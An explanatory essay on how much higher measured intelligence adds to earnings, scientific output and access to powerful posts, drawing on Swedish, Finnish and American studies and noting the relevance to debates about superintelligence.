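# How much extra intelligence buys in earnings, science and power

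## What does it mean to ask how much extra intelligence buys?

IQ tests and similar tests measure cognitive ability, meaning performance across reasoning, verbal, numerical and spatial problems. On average, people who score higher earn more, produce more science and hold somewhat more powerful positions. Economists use the term "return to ability" for the change in an outcome that goes with a given increase in ability.

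People use the same figures in arguments about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. If differences in intelligence between people bring large gains in income or influence, a system far above the human range might gain a great deal more. If the gains stop among the cleverest people, it might gain little. Both inferences are contested, and they rely on numbers with a rather odd unit.

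### The IQ scale

An IQ score is essentially a rank. *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003), a test publisher's bulletin, describes how the scores are produced. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks the results, converts the ranks to percentiles and fits those to a normal curve (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD measures how spread out the scores are; about two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, here between 85 and 115. A score of 115 means that someone did better than about 84 percent of people the same age, and a score of 130 means better than about 98 percent. The bell shape comes from the conversion, so it doesn't show how ability itself is distributed.

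IQ was originally a quotient, calculated by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical fifteen-year-old scored 150. Because mental growth comes in spurts and plateaus, the quotient was inconsistent from one age to the next, and test publishers stopped using it. Ruf suspects that the IQ near 200 often credited to Einstein is an estimate of this older kind.

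The modern IQ scale has no true zero. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ points with inches and grams. We can say 100 inches is twice 50 because zero inches means no length. No IQ score represents zero intelligence, so a person at 130 is not 30 percent smarter than a person at 100, and "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the scale. Haier adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136.

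Brookings' *Student test scores* makes that second point more strongly, arguing that test scores are at best ordinal, meaning they rank people without showing how far apart they are. Converting the scores to SDs does not fix this. In one of its examples, the measured growth in the gap between black and white American pupils from kindergarten to third grade can be zero or 0.6 SD, depending on how the analyst scales the test.

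This rules out the measure an economist would normally use, an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing per percentage change in another. Suppose people with an IQ of 115 earn 16 percent more than people with an IQ of 100. Their score is 15 percent higher, so the elasticity appears to be a little over 1. If we rescale the same test to a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the two groups score 500 and 600, a difference of 20 percent, and the elasticity drops to 0.8 even though the people and their pay are the same.

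The shape of the curve also depends partly on the scale. Diminishing returns means that each further step of ability adds less than the one before, so changing the size of the steps can make returns diminish or grow. A claim that the gains shrink above 130 applies to steps on a scale that publishers built to give a normal distribution, and may not hold on another scale. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores. If people with the highest scores earn no more than people just below them, that will be true on any scale.

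### Percent per standard deviation

Researchers mostly settle for the percentage change in earnings that goes with one more SD of ability. The usual equation, which Woessmann (2024), in *Skills and Earnings*, gives in his review of the field, is in simplified form:

ln(earnings) = b0 + b1 × ability + b2 × controls + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, ability is in SDs from the mean, the controls are other facts about the person that the researcher wants to hold fixed, and the error term covers everything else that affects earnings. The coefficient of interest is b1, which measures how earnings change with ability. Suppose it is 0.15, since Woessmann reports that most long-run studies find gains of 10 to 20 percent per SD. One extra SD then multiplies earnings by e^0.15, or 1.16, a gain of about 16 percent. Two SDs multiply them by e^0.30, or 1.35, and three by 1.57.

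Because the gains compound, a constant percentage return adds more money with each SD. Starting from 40,000 a year, the first SD adds about 6,500, the second 7,500 and the third 8,700. Anyone who says that returns diminish should therefore specify whether they mean percent or money. The equation has a single slope, b1, so the percentage gain is the same at every step. Testing whether the percentage gain shrinks at the top requires letting the slope vary, for instance by estimating a separate average for each band of scores.

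The size of an SD can also differ between populations. Woessmann gives the example of two populations in which a skill has the same effect on pay, but one varies twice as much in that skill. Its SD is twice as large, so its b1 is too. Figures from two countries are therefore comparable only if the skill varies about as much in both.

The choice of controls can matter more than any of this. Controlling for years of schooling avoids attributing the effect of a degree to ability, but it also leaves out part of ability's effect on earnings. Able pupils stay in school longer partly because they are able, and the extra schooling raises their pay. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American panel, the estimated return to ability falls by over a quarter once researchers control for schooling. In PIAAC, an OECD test of adults in 32 countries, it falls by 43 percent.

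Schooling also raises test scores. In *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, Falch and Sandgren (2008) avoided this problem by using scores from age ten, before pupils had made any choices about schooling, and earnings from age 20 to 65. They found that most of the return to ability comes through education. The estimate that doesn't control for schooling is therefore the better measure of ability's total effect on earnings, while the one that does measures only how much more the abler of two equally educated people earns.

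Neither estimate is necessarily causal. Well-connected parents may both foster a child's skills and help the child into a good job, and poor health can lower both scores and pay. In surveys that test adults, well-paid work may itself maintain skills, but a test taken before the first job rules that out. Other flaws lower the estimate. Noise in the test biases it towards zero, and in PIAAC a correction for this raises the average return from 20.0 to 23.2 percent per SD. Earnings early in a career also understate the lifetime gap.

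Comparing brothers removes much of the influence of family background. *The IQ Halo effect*, by Gwern, quotes a summary by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter of Murray's study of full brothers in their late twenties who had grown up in the same home. Men of average ability earned almost $18,000 a year less than brothers with an IQ of 120 or more, and over $9,000 more than brothers with an IQ below 80. The brothers could still differ in health or diligence, so the comparison strengthens the case that intelligence raises earnings but doesn't prove it.

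### Two curves from the same data

There are two ways to plot ability against earnings. One averages the earnings of people with the same test score (earnings given ability), and the other averages the test scores of people with the same earnings (ability given earnings). Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, note that earlier research had examined the first and neglected the second. The two plots are easy to confuse, but they can look very different.

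Suppose that ability and log earnings both follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.3, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Each extra SD of ability then goes with 0.3 SD more log earnings on average, at every level of ability. (If one SD of log earnings is 0.5, that is the 0.15 in the worked equation.) The top 1 percent of earners average 2.67 SD above the mean in log earnings. Their average ability is 0.3 times that, or 0.8 SD above the mean, which is an IQ of 112.

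Roughly one person in five has an IQ above 112. In this example the return to ability never falls, but a reader who saw only that figure might conclude that extra intelligence stops raising earnings somewhere in the upper middle of the range. The same shrinkage appears in the other direction, where the top 1 percent in ability have an average IQ of 140 but stand only 0.8 SD above the mean in earnings.

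The richest people may not be the most intelligent, because other things also affect pay. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, uses a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. For every ten people at +4 SD in intelligence, there are over 400 at around +3 SD. The most conscientious of the ten will probably be about +1.5 SD in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 400 will be about +3 SD, for a total of 6. So the richest person probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though more intelligence always helps. Extreme intelligence might also do some harm of its own, and Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but the pattern can arise without them.

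The argument explains why top earners are less exceptional in ability than in pay, but not why average ability would stop rising with pay. With a correlation of 0.3, average IQ should keep rising slowly, from about 108 in the top tenth of earners to 112 in the top hundredth and 115 in the top thousandth. A plateau among the best paid, such as Keuschnigg and colleagues report for Sweden, would still need an explanation.

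The choice of horizontal axis can mislead in the opposite direction. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) sorts Finnish men into percentiles of earnings, as the Swedish study does. On a normal curve, percentiles are further apart at the ends than in the middle. Going from the 50th to the 60th covers 0.25 SD, while going from the 90th to the 99th covers more than 1 SD. Even the plain 0.3 case bends upward near the top of that axis, so a curve that steepens there is weaker evidence of growing returns than it looks.

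### The thin top of the scale

On a normal curve, about 1 person in 44 is above +2 SD, 1 in 740 above +3 SD (IQ 145) and 1 in 32,000 above +4 SD (IQ 160). Terviö's strictest sample, which is very large for psychology, has 336,000 men. It should contain about 450 men above +3 SD and about ten above +4 SD. We can learn almost nothing about either group from an ordinary survey of a few thousand people.

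Further up the scale, IQ scores correspond to very few people or none. The normal curve predicts that about one person in a billion reaches an IQ of 190 (+6 SD), which is perhaps eight people alive today. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet test, the subject of Ruf's bulletin, has an extended score with a theoretical limit of 225. The curve predicts that fewer than one person in ten quadrillion would reach that limit, and far fewer people than that have ever lived, so such a score can only be an extrapolation. If something outperforms every human, its rank among humans doesn't show by how much.

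Long before that point, many tests run out of hard questions. Standard IQs tend to stop at 150 to 160, and Ruf wrote in 2003 that no test designed for adults had enough difficult items to separate highly able adults from one another. Her bulletin was promoting a test meant to fix this. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Schneider and Krüger, 2026) still lists such ceiling effects among the limits of traditional tests for the highly gifted. Haier notes that high scores also tend to have a larger margin of error.

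Some data sets also cap the ability score. Nordic armies record ability in stanines, a nine-step scale with steps half an SD wide, and everyone from about IQ 126 upward, roughly the top 4 percent, gets a 9. The cap lowers the recorded scores of the ablest top earners, which flattens the top of the curve showing average ability at each level of earnings. It steepens the top of the curve showing average earnings at each level of ability, because the average person at step 9 is 0.69 SD abler than the average person at step 8, while the difference between steps 7 and 8 is 0.49 SD. Even a constant return to ability would therefore appear as a larger jump at the last step.

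A test's ceiling can lower correlations even when few people reach it. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, ninth-grade pupils took the version of a test that its developers recommend for high-ability pupils of that age. Fewer than about 5 percent got a perfect score on any part, but the researchers still warned that the correlations between test scores and later achievement would come out too low.

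One remedy is to give able children a test meant for older ones. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, found most of its participants by giving seventh-graders the SAT, a college entrance exam for high-school students. Lubinski and Benbow, who have long worked on these data, write in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) that the top 1 percent covers over a third of the whole range of ability. An ordinary school test would miss most of the differences within that third. But the study recruited the children through talent searches, as *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes, so it can compare very able people only with even abler ones, not with people of average ability.

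## How much more do people with higher scores earn, and does the gain stop at the top?

Over most of the range of ability, people who score one standard deviation (SD) higher earn roughly 10 to 25 percent more, though the figure varies a lot between groups of earners. The widest comparison in Woessmann's review uses PIAAC, which tests adults' numeracy and literacy rather than IQ itself. Americans who score one SD higher in numeracy earn 22.6 percent more at ages 25 to 34 and 27.9 percent more at ages 35 to 54. The figure for the older group is probably closer to the gap in lifetime earnings.

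The gap probably widens with age partly because employers need time to find out how able their workers are. Altonji and Pierret, whose work Woessmann summarises, followed men in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and found almost no relation between test scores and wages at the start of a career. After ten years of work, each additional SD in test scores went with 10.5 percent higher wages, while the wage gain from schooling had shrunk. Firms seem to base pay on diplomas at first, because they can see them, and on ability later.

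The return also varies widely between countries: it is 10.7 percent in Greece and 45.5 percent in Singapore. The United States has the highest return of the OECD countries in PIAAC, and all four Nordic countries fall between 12 and 15 percent. Returns are lower where unions are strong, employment protection is strict and the public sector is large, and higher where the economy has recently grown fast. The figures therefore partly reflect how pay is set, and a Swede may gain less in wages than an American whose ability adds as much to output.

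American earnings returns to cognitive skills rose in the 1980s and later fell. Castex and Dechter put the fall at 30 to 50 percent between the 1980s and the 2000s. In *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, a 2024 working paper, Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa attribute the decline to changes in how skills are distributed among people entering work, rather than to employers valuing ability less. The fall is unusual, since the average return across ten countries with comparable surveys rose slightly between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. The return stayed at 11 to 13 percent in Sweden from 1992 to 2013, but dropped from 18 to 13 percent in Finland between 2001 and 2015.

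Higher ability probably causes some of the extra earnings. In Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment of the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned young children to classrooms, and those placed in classrooms that raised test scores earned more at age 27. Those classrooms may also have taught diligence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ability. Hanushek and colleagues instead used changes in American compulsory schooling laws, which raised some people's skills for reasons that had little to do with their families. Their estimates were larger than the plain correlation, though less precise.

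Earnings also depend on which ability a person has. Delaney and Devereux (2026), in *The Math-Verbal Divide*, followed English pupils from their national exams at 16 until age 34. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in mathematics was associated with 29 percent higher earnings at ages 30 to 34, compared with 14 percent for verbal skills. On a normal curve that move is 1.35 SD, so the figures come to about 21 and 10 percent per SD. Verbal skills strongly predicted going to university and finishing a degree, but pupils with strong verbal skills tended to choose fields that pay less, while strong mathematicians went into science, engineering and other well-paid subjects. Part of the return to ability therefore depends on the field people choose.

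### The Swedish plateau

An average return is a poor guide to the top few percent of earners, because there are too few of them to move it much. Keuschnigg and colleagues studied them directly in a sample of 59,387 Swedish men who had taken the army's compulsory test at 18 or 19 and whose wages they followed for 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose with wages through the middle of the distribution. It levelled off near 1 SD above the mean, or an IQ of about 115, among men earning more than about €60,000 a year, roughly the top tenth. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

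Men in the top 1 percent by pay earned twice as much as those in the top 2 to 3 percent, according to a summary by Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. The researchers found that ability also levels off with occupational prestige, though less strongly, and doesn't differ between accountants and judges or members of parliament.

Keuschnigg and colleagues credit family resources and luck, especially early luck that builds on itself. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the 2012 model by Denrell and Liu behind this idea. They simulated people of differing skill going through a series of trials in which each success makes the next more likely. When that feedback is strong, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than people with somewhat fewer. A lucky start adds far more to the totals of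 the moderately skilled than to those of the most skilled, who would have succeeded anyway. The moderately skilled are also far more numerous, so they fill most of the places at the top.

This would produce a plateau, or even the dip. But the model shows only that strong feedback could do this, and the Swedish data don't measure how much early luck each man had.

### The opposite result in Finland and Norway

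Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, plotted the same kind of curve for over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found it steepest at the top. Men in the top percentile of earnings scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than men in the bottom percentile. Almost no top earners had low scores, but some men with high scores earned very little.

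In Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, Tyler Cowen linked the result to a claim in his book *Talent* that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. The averages don't show this, since roughly one person in six scores more than 1 SD above the middle. But the claim could still be true, because the top 1 percent of earners is a much broader group than the very top performers.

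In Terviö's 2023 note, a preliminary draft, 29 percent of Finnish men in the top percentile of earnings had the highest ability stanine, a 9. Scores had drifted upward and more than the intended 4 percent of conscripts were getting a 9, so comparing 29 percent with 4 percent overstates the difference. The average man at the 80th percentile of earnings was at about the 60th percentile of ability. At the 90th percentile of earnings, he was at the 68th percentile of ability, and in the top percentile of earnings, he was at the 80th.

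Suppose again that ability and log earnings both follow a normal curve, this time with a correlation of 0.4, which would put the top percentile of ability about 1 SD above the middle in log earnings. The three figures would then be about 60, 65 and 78. The Finnish curve climbs near the top roughly as it would on a percentile axis if the return to ability were constant. This is good evidence against a plateau but only weak evidence that returns grow, and it makes Sweden the exception.

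Among Finnish men with below-median earnings, the middle 50% of ability scores at each earnings level span about 1.5 SD. At the top of the earnings distribution, they span only 0.9 SD. The spread would be the same at every level under the simple normal model, so high pay in Finland seems to require a minimum level of ability, though the test's ceiling may explain some of the narrowing.

### Why might Sweden differ?

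The Swedish sample is smaller, and Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023) points out that its top 1 percent is only about 590 men. That is still enough to estimate their average ability with a margin of error of around 0.04 SD. In the simple model, ability would rise by more than 0.5 SD between the 90th percentile and the top 1 percent, which is too large to be hidden by sampling error.

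The way the researchers selected the men looks like a better explanation. According to the sample description quoted by Wash Park Prophet, the men joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003, and some had taken the army test as early as 1971. Even a man who was 18 in 1977 was already 32 in 1991, so the sample must include some very late starters. It covers fewer than one in ten of the 670,203 men who entered work between 1991 and 2003. Terviö's main sample instead takes whole birth years, from 1962 to 1974. Late starters who become top earners may well differ from other top earners. But the Swedish and Finnish curves look very similar below the top tenth, so any selection effect would have to distort only the top.

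Top-coding, the practice of hiding the highest incomes in a data set, works in the wrong direction to explain the difference between the Finnish and Swedish results. Finland's statistics office replaces each wage in the top 1 percent with the median of that group, which affects almost 90 percent of the yearly wages of men in the top earnings percentile. This blurs the ranking of the highest earners, so if it has any effect, it should flatten the Finnish curve. The Swedish registers give full incomes.

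Terviö suggests two other possibilities. The first involves business owners, who can often take their profits as capital income or leave them in the company. If the ablest Swedish owners did so more than others, they would drop out of the top of the wage ranking. The Swedish study ranks men by wages, while the Finnish measure adds entrepreneurial income. But leaving entrepreneurial income out of the Finnish measure made little difference.

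The second is effort on the test. Swedes took it before military service, while Finns took it in their first weeks as conscripts. If future top earners in Sweden were especially likely not to try hard, their scores would be too low. Terviö also considers whether the two economies reward ability differently at the top, but could not think of a mechanism for this.

Luck and family help can't be the whole answer, because Finns and Norwegians have both. These advantages would have to matter more at the top in Sweden, or compound more strongly there. Swedish finance does look like this. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in the industry rose sharply but its workers' talent did not improve, either on average or at the top. However, they were not studying the plateau, and Finland could also have an industry with high pay and unremarkable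 talent. The disagreement is unresolved for now, and I lean towards something in the Swedish sample or measure as the explanation.

### Does extra ability stop paying?

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it describes the ability of people at each level of earnings, so we can't work out from it alone what an able person can expect to earn.

A rough calculation shows that each step of ability would still improve a man's chances of very high pay even if the top 1 percent of Swedish earners scored no higher on average than the earners just below them. Suppose the top 1 percent average 0.9 SD above the mean in ability, and their scores have an SD of 0.9. About 17 percent of them would then be in the top stanine, which holds 4 percent of all men. A man in that stanine would be about four times as likely as the average man to reach the top 1 percent of earners. A man one stanine lower would be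 just under three times as likely, and a man in the stanine below that just under twice as likely.

Terviö also plotted earnings by test score for Finland. Average earnings rank rises almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of scores, then slightly faster. Among men in the top percentile of scores, 11 percent of yearly wages were in the top 1 percent of all wages in the country. Here too the percentile axis exaggerates the steepening, while the top-coding hides some of what the most able men earn. The gain shows no sign of stopping within the range the test can measure.

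Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no point beyond which higher ability stopped helping or did harm, contrary to a common claim in popular books. They looked at education, work, health and social life among 48,558 people from four long-running studies, which were two American youth surveys that began in 1979 and 1997, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and the British Cohort Study. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better on most of these outcomes. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, an extra 0.1 percent of the variation between people.

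This is strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 100 or 120, since over 4,000 people in a group that size should score above 120. It is much weaker evidence about the highest scores, because only about 65 people should score above 145, and a bend that affected so few would barely change the overall fit.

Evidence about the top of the scale has to come from samples chosen for high scores. In the early 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren, most with IQs of 140 or more, and Gensowski (2018) used their records to study lifetime earnings. Woessmann lists Gensowski's study among those that find a significant earnings premium for cognitive skills, so people with higher scores seem to have earned more even within this group. More conscientious people also earned more. The children took an early test that calculated IQ from mental age, and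 they built their careers in mid-century America, so I trust the direction of the result more than any exact figure. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth makes similar comparisons with more recent cohorts.

### One percent within a country, six percent between countries

All these figures compare people in the same economy and count only each person's own earnings. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that this misses most of the benefit. Within a country, one more IQ point goes with about 1 percent more income, while between countries, one more point of average IQ goes with about 6 percent more income per person. Compounded over 15 points, those differences come to about 16 percent and 140 percent.

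Jones's explanation is that intelligence has side effects that benefit other people, several of which he described in an interview with Quartz. More intelligent people tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings finance other people's businesses. They also tend to cooperate more, which should improve politics. Teams with a higher average IQ perform better. People also work harder or better around productive colleagues. A meta-analysis by Herbst and Mas found that a 10 percent rise in co-workers' productivity raises a person's own by 1.2 percent.

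That last effect is small on its own. If everyone became 1 percent more productive and each person then gained 0.12 percent from their colleagues, who gained in turn from theirs, the total would settle at about 1.14 percent. Saving, cooperation and teamwork would have to supply nearly all of the gap between 1 and 6. Studies of individuals and teams can show that such effects exist without showing that they are large enough for whole countries. Jones also reports that the relation is only about a third as strong between American states as between countries. That could be because much of the benefit works through national politics and national savings, or because countries differ in many other ways that states do not.

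The national IQ figures are of poor quality. For many low-income countries they come from small, unrepresentative samples, and compilers have sometimes filled gaps with the scores of neighbouring countries. Random errors would only weaken the measured link between IQ and income. But if people in poor countries score low partly because they have less practice with such tests, the data will show a link even if ability plays no part.

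Causation could also run from income to scores, since richer countries feed their children better, treat more of their illnesses and keep them in school longer. National scores can change quickly. Terviö reports that the average stanine of Finnish conscripts rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 just before the army reset its scale in 1996, a gain of about 6 IQ points in roughly 15 years. Genes don't change that fast, so schooling, living conditions or familiarity with tests must have caused most of the gain. If a country grows rich for some unrelated reason, its scores will probably rise afterwards, and a comparison of countries at a single date will include that rise in Jones's 6 percent.

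## Do higher scores bring more scientific output and more power?

Pay can understate how much more an able scientist produces. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley compared salaries with output in research laboratories and found that a researcher had to produce 30 to 50 percent more to win a 10 percent raise. Greater ability could therefore raise earnings modestly but discoveries much more, so it makes sense to count papers and patents directly.

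### Differences within the top 1 percent

Much of the evidence on very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how the children were selected. They first had to score in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test. They then took the SAT at 12 or 13, four or five years early. Most had not studied algebra, so they had to reason through problems that older pupils had practised in class. A mathematics score of 390 out of 800 put a child in roughly the top 1 in 100, a score of 500 in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. The verbal cut-offs were lower.

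By age 33, about 25 percent of the 1-in-100 group had a doctorate (a PhD or a degree in medicine or law), compared with over 30 percent of the 1-in-200 group and over 50 percent of the 1-in-10,000 group. The rate for the whole country was about 1 percent. But the groups took the test up to ten years apart, so part of the difference between them could be due to changes over that period.

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow avoided this problem in 2005 by making comparisons within each of the first two groups. They compared what the top and bottom quarters in mathematics, whose average scores were 620 and 455, had done 20 years later. The top quarter had more doctorates in science and mathematics and more patents. They were also more likely to earn at least the median income for their sex and to have a permanent academic post (tenure) at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. In the same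 year, 79 academics and administrators had stated in a letter in *Science* that there was little evidence that top scorers have more successful scientific careers. That claim now looks wrong, at least for mathematics scores at this age.

Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people from the 1-in-10,000 group with 586 people who had been graduate students at leading American departments of engineering, mathematics and physical science. By their mid-thirties, similar shares of both groups held tenured or tenure-track posts at top-50 universities, so one test at age 12 predicted this outcome about as well as admission to an elite doctoral programme did. But 26.6 percent of the former graduate students held at least one patent, compared with 14.5 percent of the 1-in-10,000 group and 19 percent of those in it who had qualified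 on mathematics. Training and choice of field evidently matter a good deal for invention, even among people this able.

The proportional gain in doctorates was smaller at the very top. Children who scored in the top 1 in 100 were about 25 times as likely as the average American to earn a doctorate, and those in the top 1 in 10,000 were about twice as likely as the top 1 in 100. The second gain is smaller partly because a rate of 25 percent can at most quadruple. Families who enter their children in talent searches probably also care more about education than most, which would inflate the 25-fold difference.

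Tenure is scarcer, so a difference has more room to show. According to *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), 4.1 percent of 1,650 people from the top 1 percent had earned tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test. Lubinski and Benbow give comparable figures for two samples from the top 1 in 10,000 after roughly three decades: 7.5 percent in their own study and 4.3 percent in Duke University's talent search. The top 1 in 10,000 had about ten fewer years to get tenure, so the final gap is probably larger, but it doesn't look enormous.

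### Inventors and Olympiad contestants

In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion and colleagues studied a whole population of Finnish men, linking patents to scores on the army's ability test for conscripts. About 7 percent of men with the highest visuospatial score (a measure of how well people handle shapes and patterns) hold patents, compared with under 1 percent of men below the median. The relation remained when the researchers compared brothers close in age, so family background can't explain all of it.

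A constant percentage return to ability could produce the curve's apparent steep rise at the top. If the chance of holding a patent doubled with each SD of ability, and the highest score covered the top 4 percent, men with that score would be about seven times as likely to hold a patent as men below the median. The Finnish figures therefore count against a plateau, but they don't show that the percentage gain grows.

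Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* covers a much more select group, people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends only a handful of its best school pupils, so everyone in the sample was exceptional. Even within this group, each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. Over ten points, that compounds to about 29 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations. Olympiad scores reflect training and interest as well as ability, and they can't be converted into IQ points.

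### Eight steps to a paper

Shockley also tried to explain why scientific output is so uneven. Some people in the laboratories he studied published at least fifty times as much as others, a far wider spread than in, say, running speed. He suggested that publishing a paper requires several steps, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing it up, using criticism, and having the determination to submit the paper and revise it. If output is proportional to the product of eight such factors, someone 10 percent better at each will produce 1.1^8, or 2.1, times as much, and someone 50 percent better at each will produce 26 times as much. A fiftyfold gap requires an advantage of about 63 percent at every step.

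The model also explains why some brilliant people publish almost nothing, since one factor near zero brings the whole product close to zero. How much intelligence matters in the model depends on whether the same people are good at every step. Suppose that someone one SD better at a step does it 10 percent better. If one ability governed all eight steps, a person one SD above average in it would produce 2.1 times the typical output. If eight unrelated abilities governed them, strengths and weaknesses would partly cancel, and a person one SD above average in overall productivity would produce only about 1.3 times the typical output.

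The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Several of Shockley's steps depend on persistence and on taking criticism well, which IQ tests don't measure. If higher cognitive ability improved only three of the eight steps, each by 10 percent, output would rise by a third. A single score can also miss talent. As a schoolboy, Shockley took the test for Terman's study and scored too low to get in, as did Luis Alvarez, another future Nobel laureate. Lubinski and Benbow blame the test's emphasis on verbal ability and think a mathematics test would have identified both.

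### Ability or early recognition?

Small early successes that build on each other can also produce a skewed distribution of output, as in the Denrell and Liu model of luck, so the skew doesn't prove that multiplied abilities caused it. A child with a high score may get into a better school, then a better university, then a laboratory with more money, and each step makes the next paper easier to write. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is especially open to this objection because its founder, Julian Stanley, set out to help the children as well as to study them. At summer programmes, children who scored 500 on either section could finish a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who scored 700 could cover at least twice as much. Lubinski and Benbow themselves conclude that enough extra opportunities of this kind make an outstanding career more likely.

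Holding education fixed removes part of the problem. Park, Lubinski and Benbow did this in 2008 with 1,586 people from the top 1 percent, in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. They grouped people by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and found that, within each group, those with higher SAT mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The results held after they allowed for the university's standing. This comparison might even understate the effect of ability, because people who earned a doctorate with a lower score probably had more of something else that helps with research, such as diligence. It doesn't rule out differences in supervisors, jobs or grants as explanations.

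Spatial ability provides a cleaner test because universities rarely look at it. In the late 1970s, 563 of the talent-search children took spatial tests as well as the SAT. Admissions officers never saw the spatial scores, so they can't have rewarded them. By age 48, 160 of the children had a patent or a refereed publication. Their SAT scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in which of four fields they had succeeded in, and adding the spatial scores raised that to 18 percent. However, this result concerns the kind of work people did, not how much they did.

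The Olympiad study comes closest to separating talent from recognition. Medals depend on points alone, so a contestant one point above a cut-off gets a better medal than an almost equally good one just below it. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that the better medal led contestants to produce more mathematics later. They also found that contestants from poorer countries published considerably less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, which suggests that the opportunities available to young mathematicians mattered a lot.

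The history of women's education supports the same conclusion. Lubinski and colleagues list doctorate rates from three American studies of people in the top 1 percent. In Terman's study from the 1920s, 27 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women earned a doctorate. The rates were 30 and 5 percent in a study from 1960, and 28 and 24 percent in the first two groups of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, who took the SAT in the 1970s. The women in all three studies had been similarly exceptional as children, but those in the last were about five times as likely to earn the degree as those in the first two. Ability probably raises scientific output, but how much depends heavily on what people are allowed and encouraged to do with it.

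### Who reaches powerful posts?

Four decades later, 2.3 percent of the 1,650 precocious children were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The best data on power more broadly are again Swedish. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched politicians and members of other professions to their scores on the army test. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman later drew on this analysis in an argument about AI. The table converts the paper's averages for 2011 into SDs above the mean for men born between 1951 and 1980. For the leadership score, a psychologist interviewed conscripts and rated them on qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability.

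| Position | Cognitive ability (SD above mean) | Leadership score (SD above mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Academic economists | 1.0 | 0.4 |
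| Doctors | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The army gave leadership scores only to men who scored at least 5 out of 9 on the cognitive test, so the comparison group in the second column is somewhat more able than the one in the first.

Average ability rises with rank within politics and within business, but it tracks power poorly across professions. The average member of parliament has an IQ of about 110 and the average doctor about 118, and academic economists outscore the people who run large companies. Swedish mayors score slightly lower than members of parliament, even though they oversee schools, child care and care for the elderly, and many people consider the job more influential than an ordinary seat in parliament.

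Family connections don't explain why politicians score above average. Elected politicians outscored their own brothers, and that gap was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Politicians' fathers were also spread almost evenly across the income distribution, much more so than the fathers of doctors and heads of large companies.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used army records for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, one with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability and 92 percent in non-cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. He was also taller than 74 percent of men. In an estimate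 of how much each trait raised a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, non-cognitive ability had 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. By that estimate, an extra centimetre of height raised his chance about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

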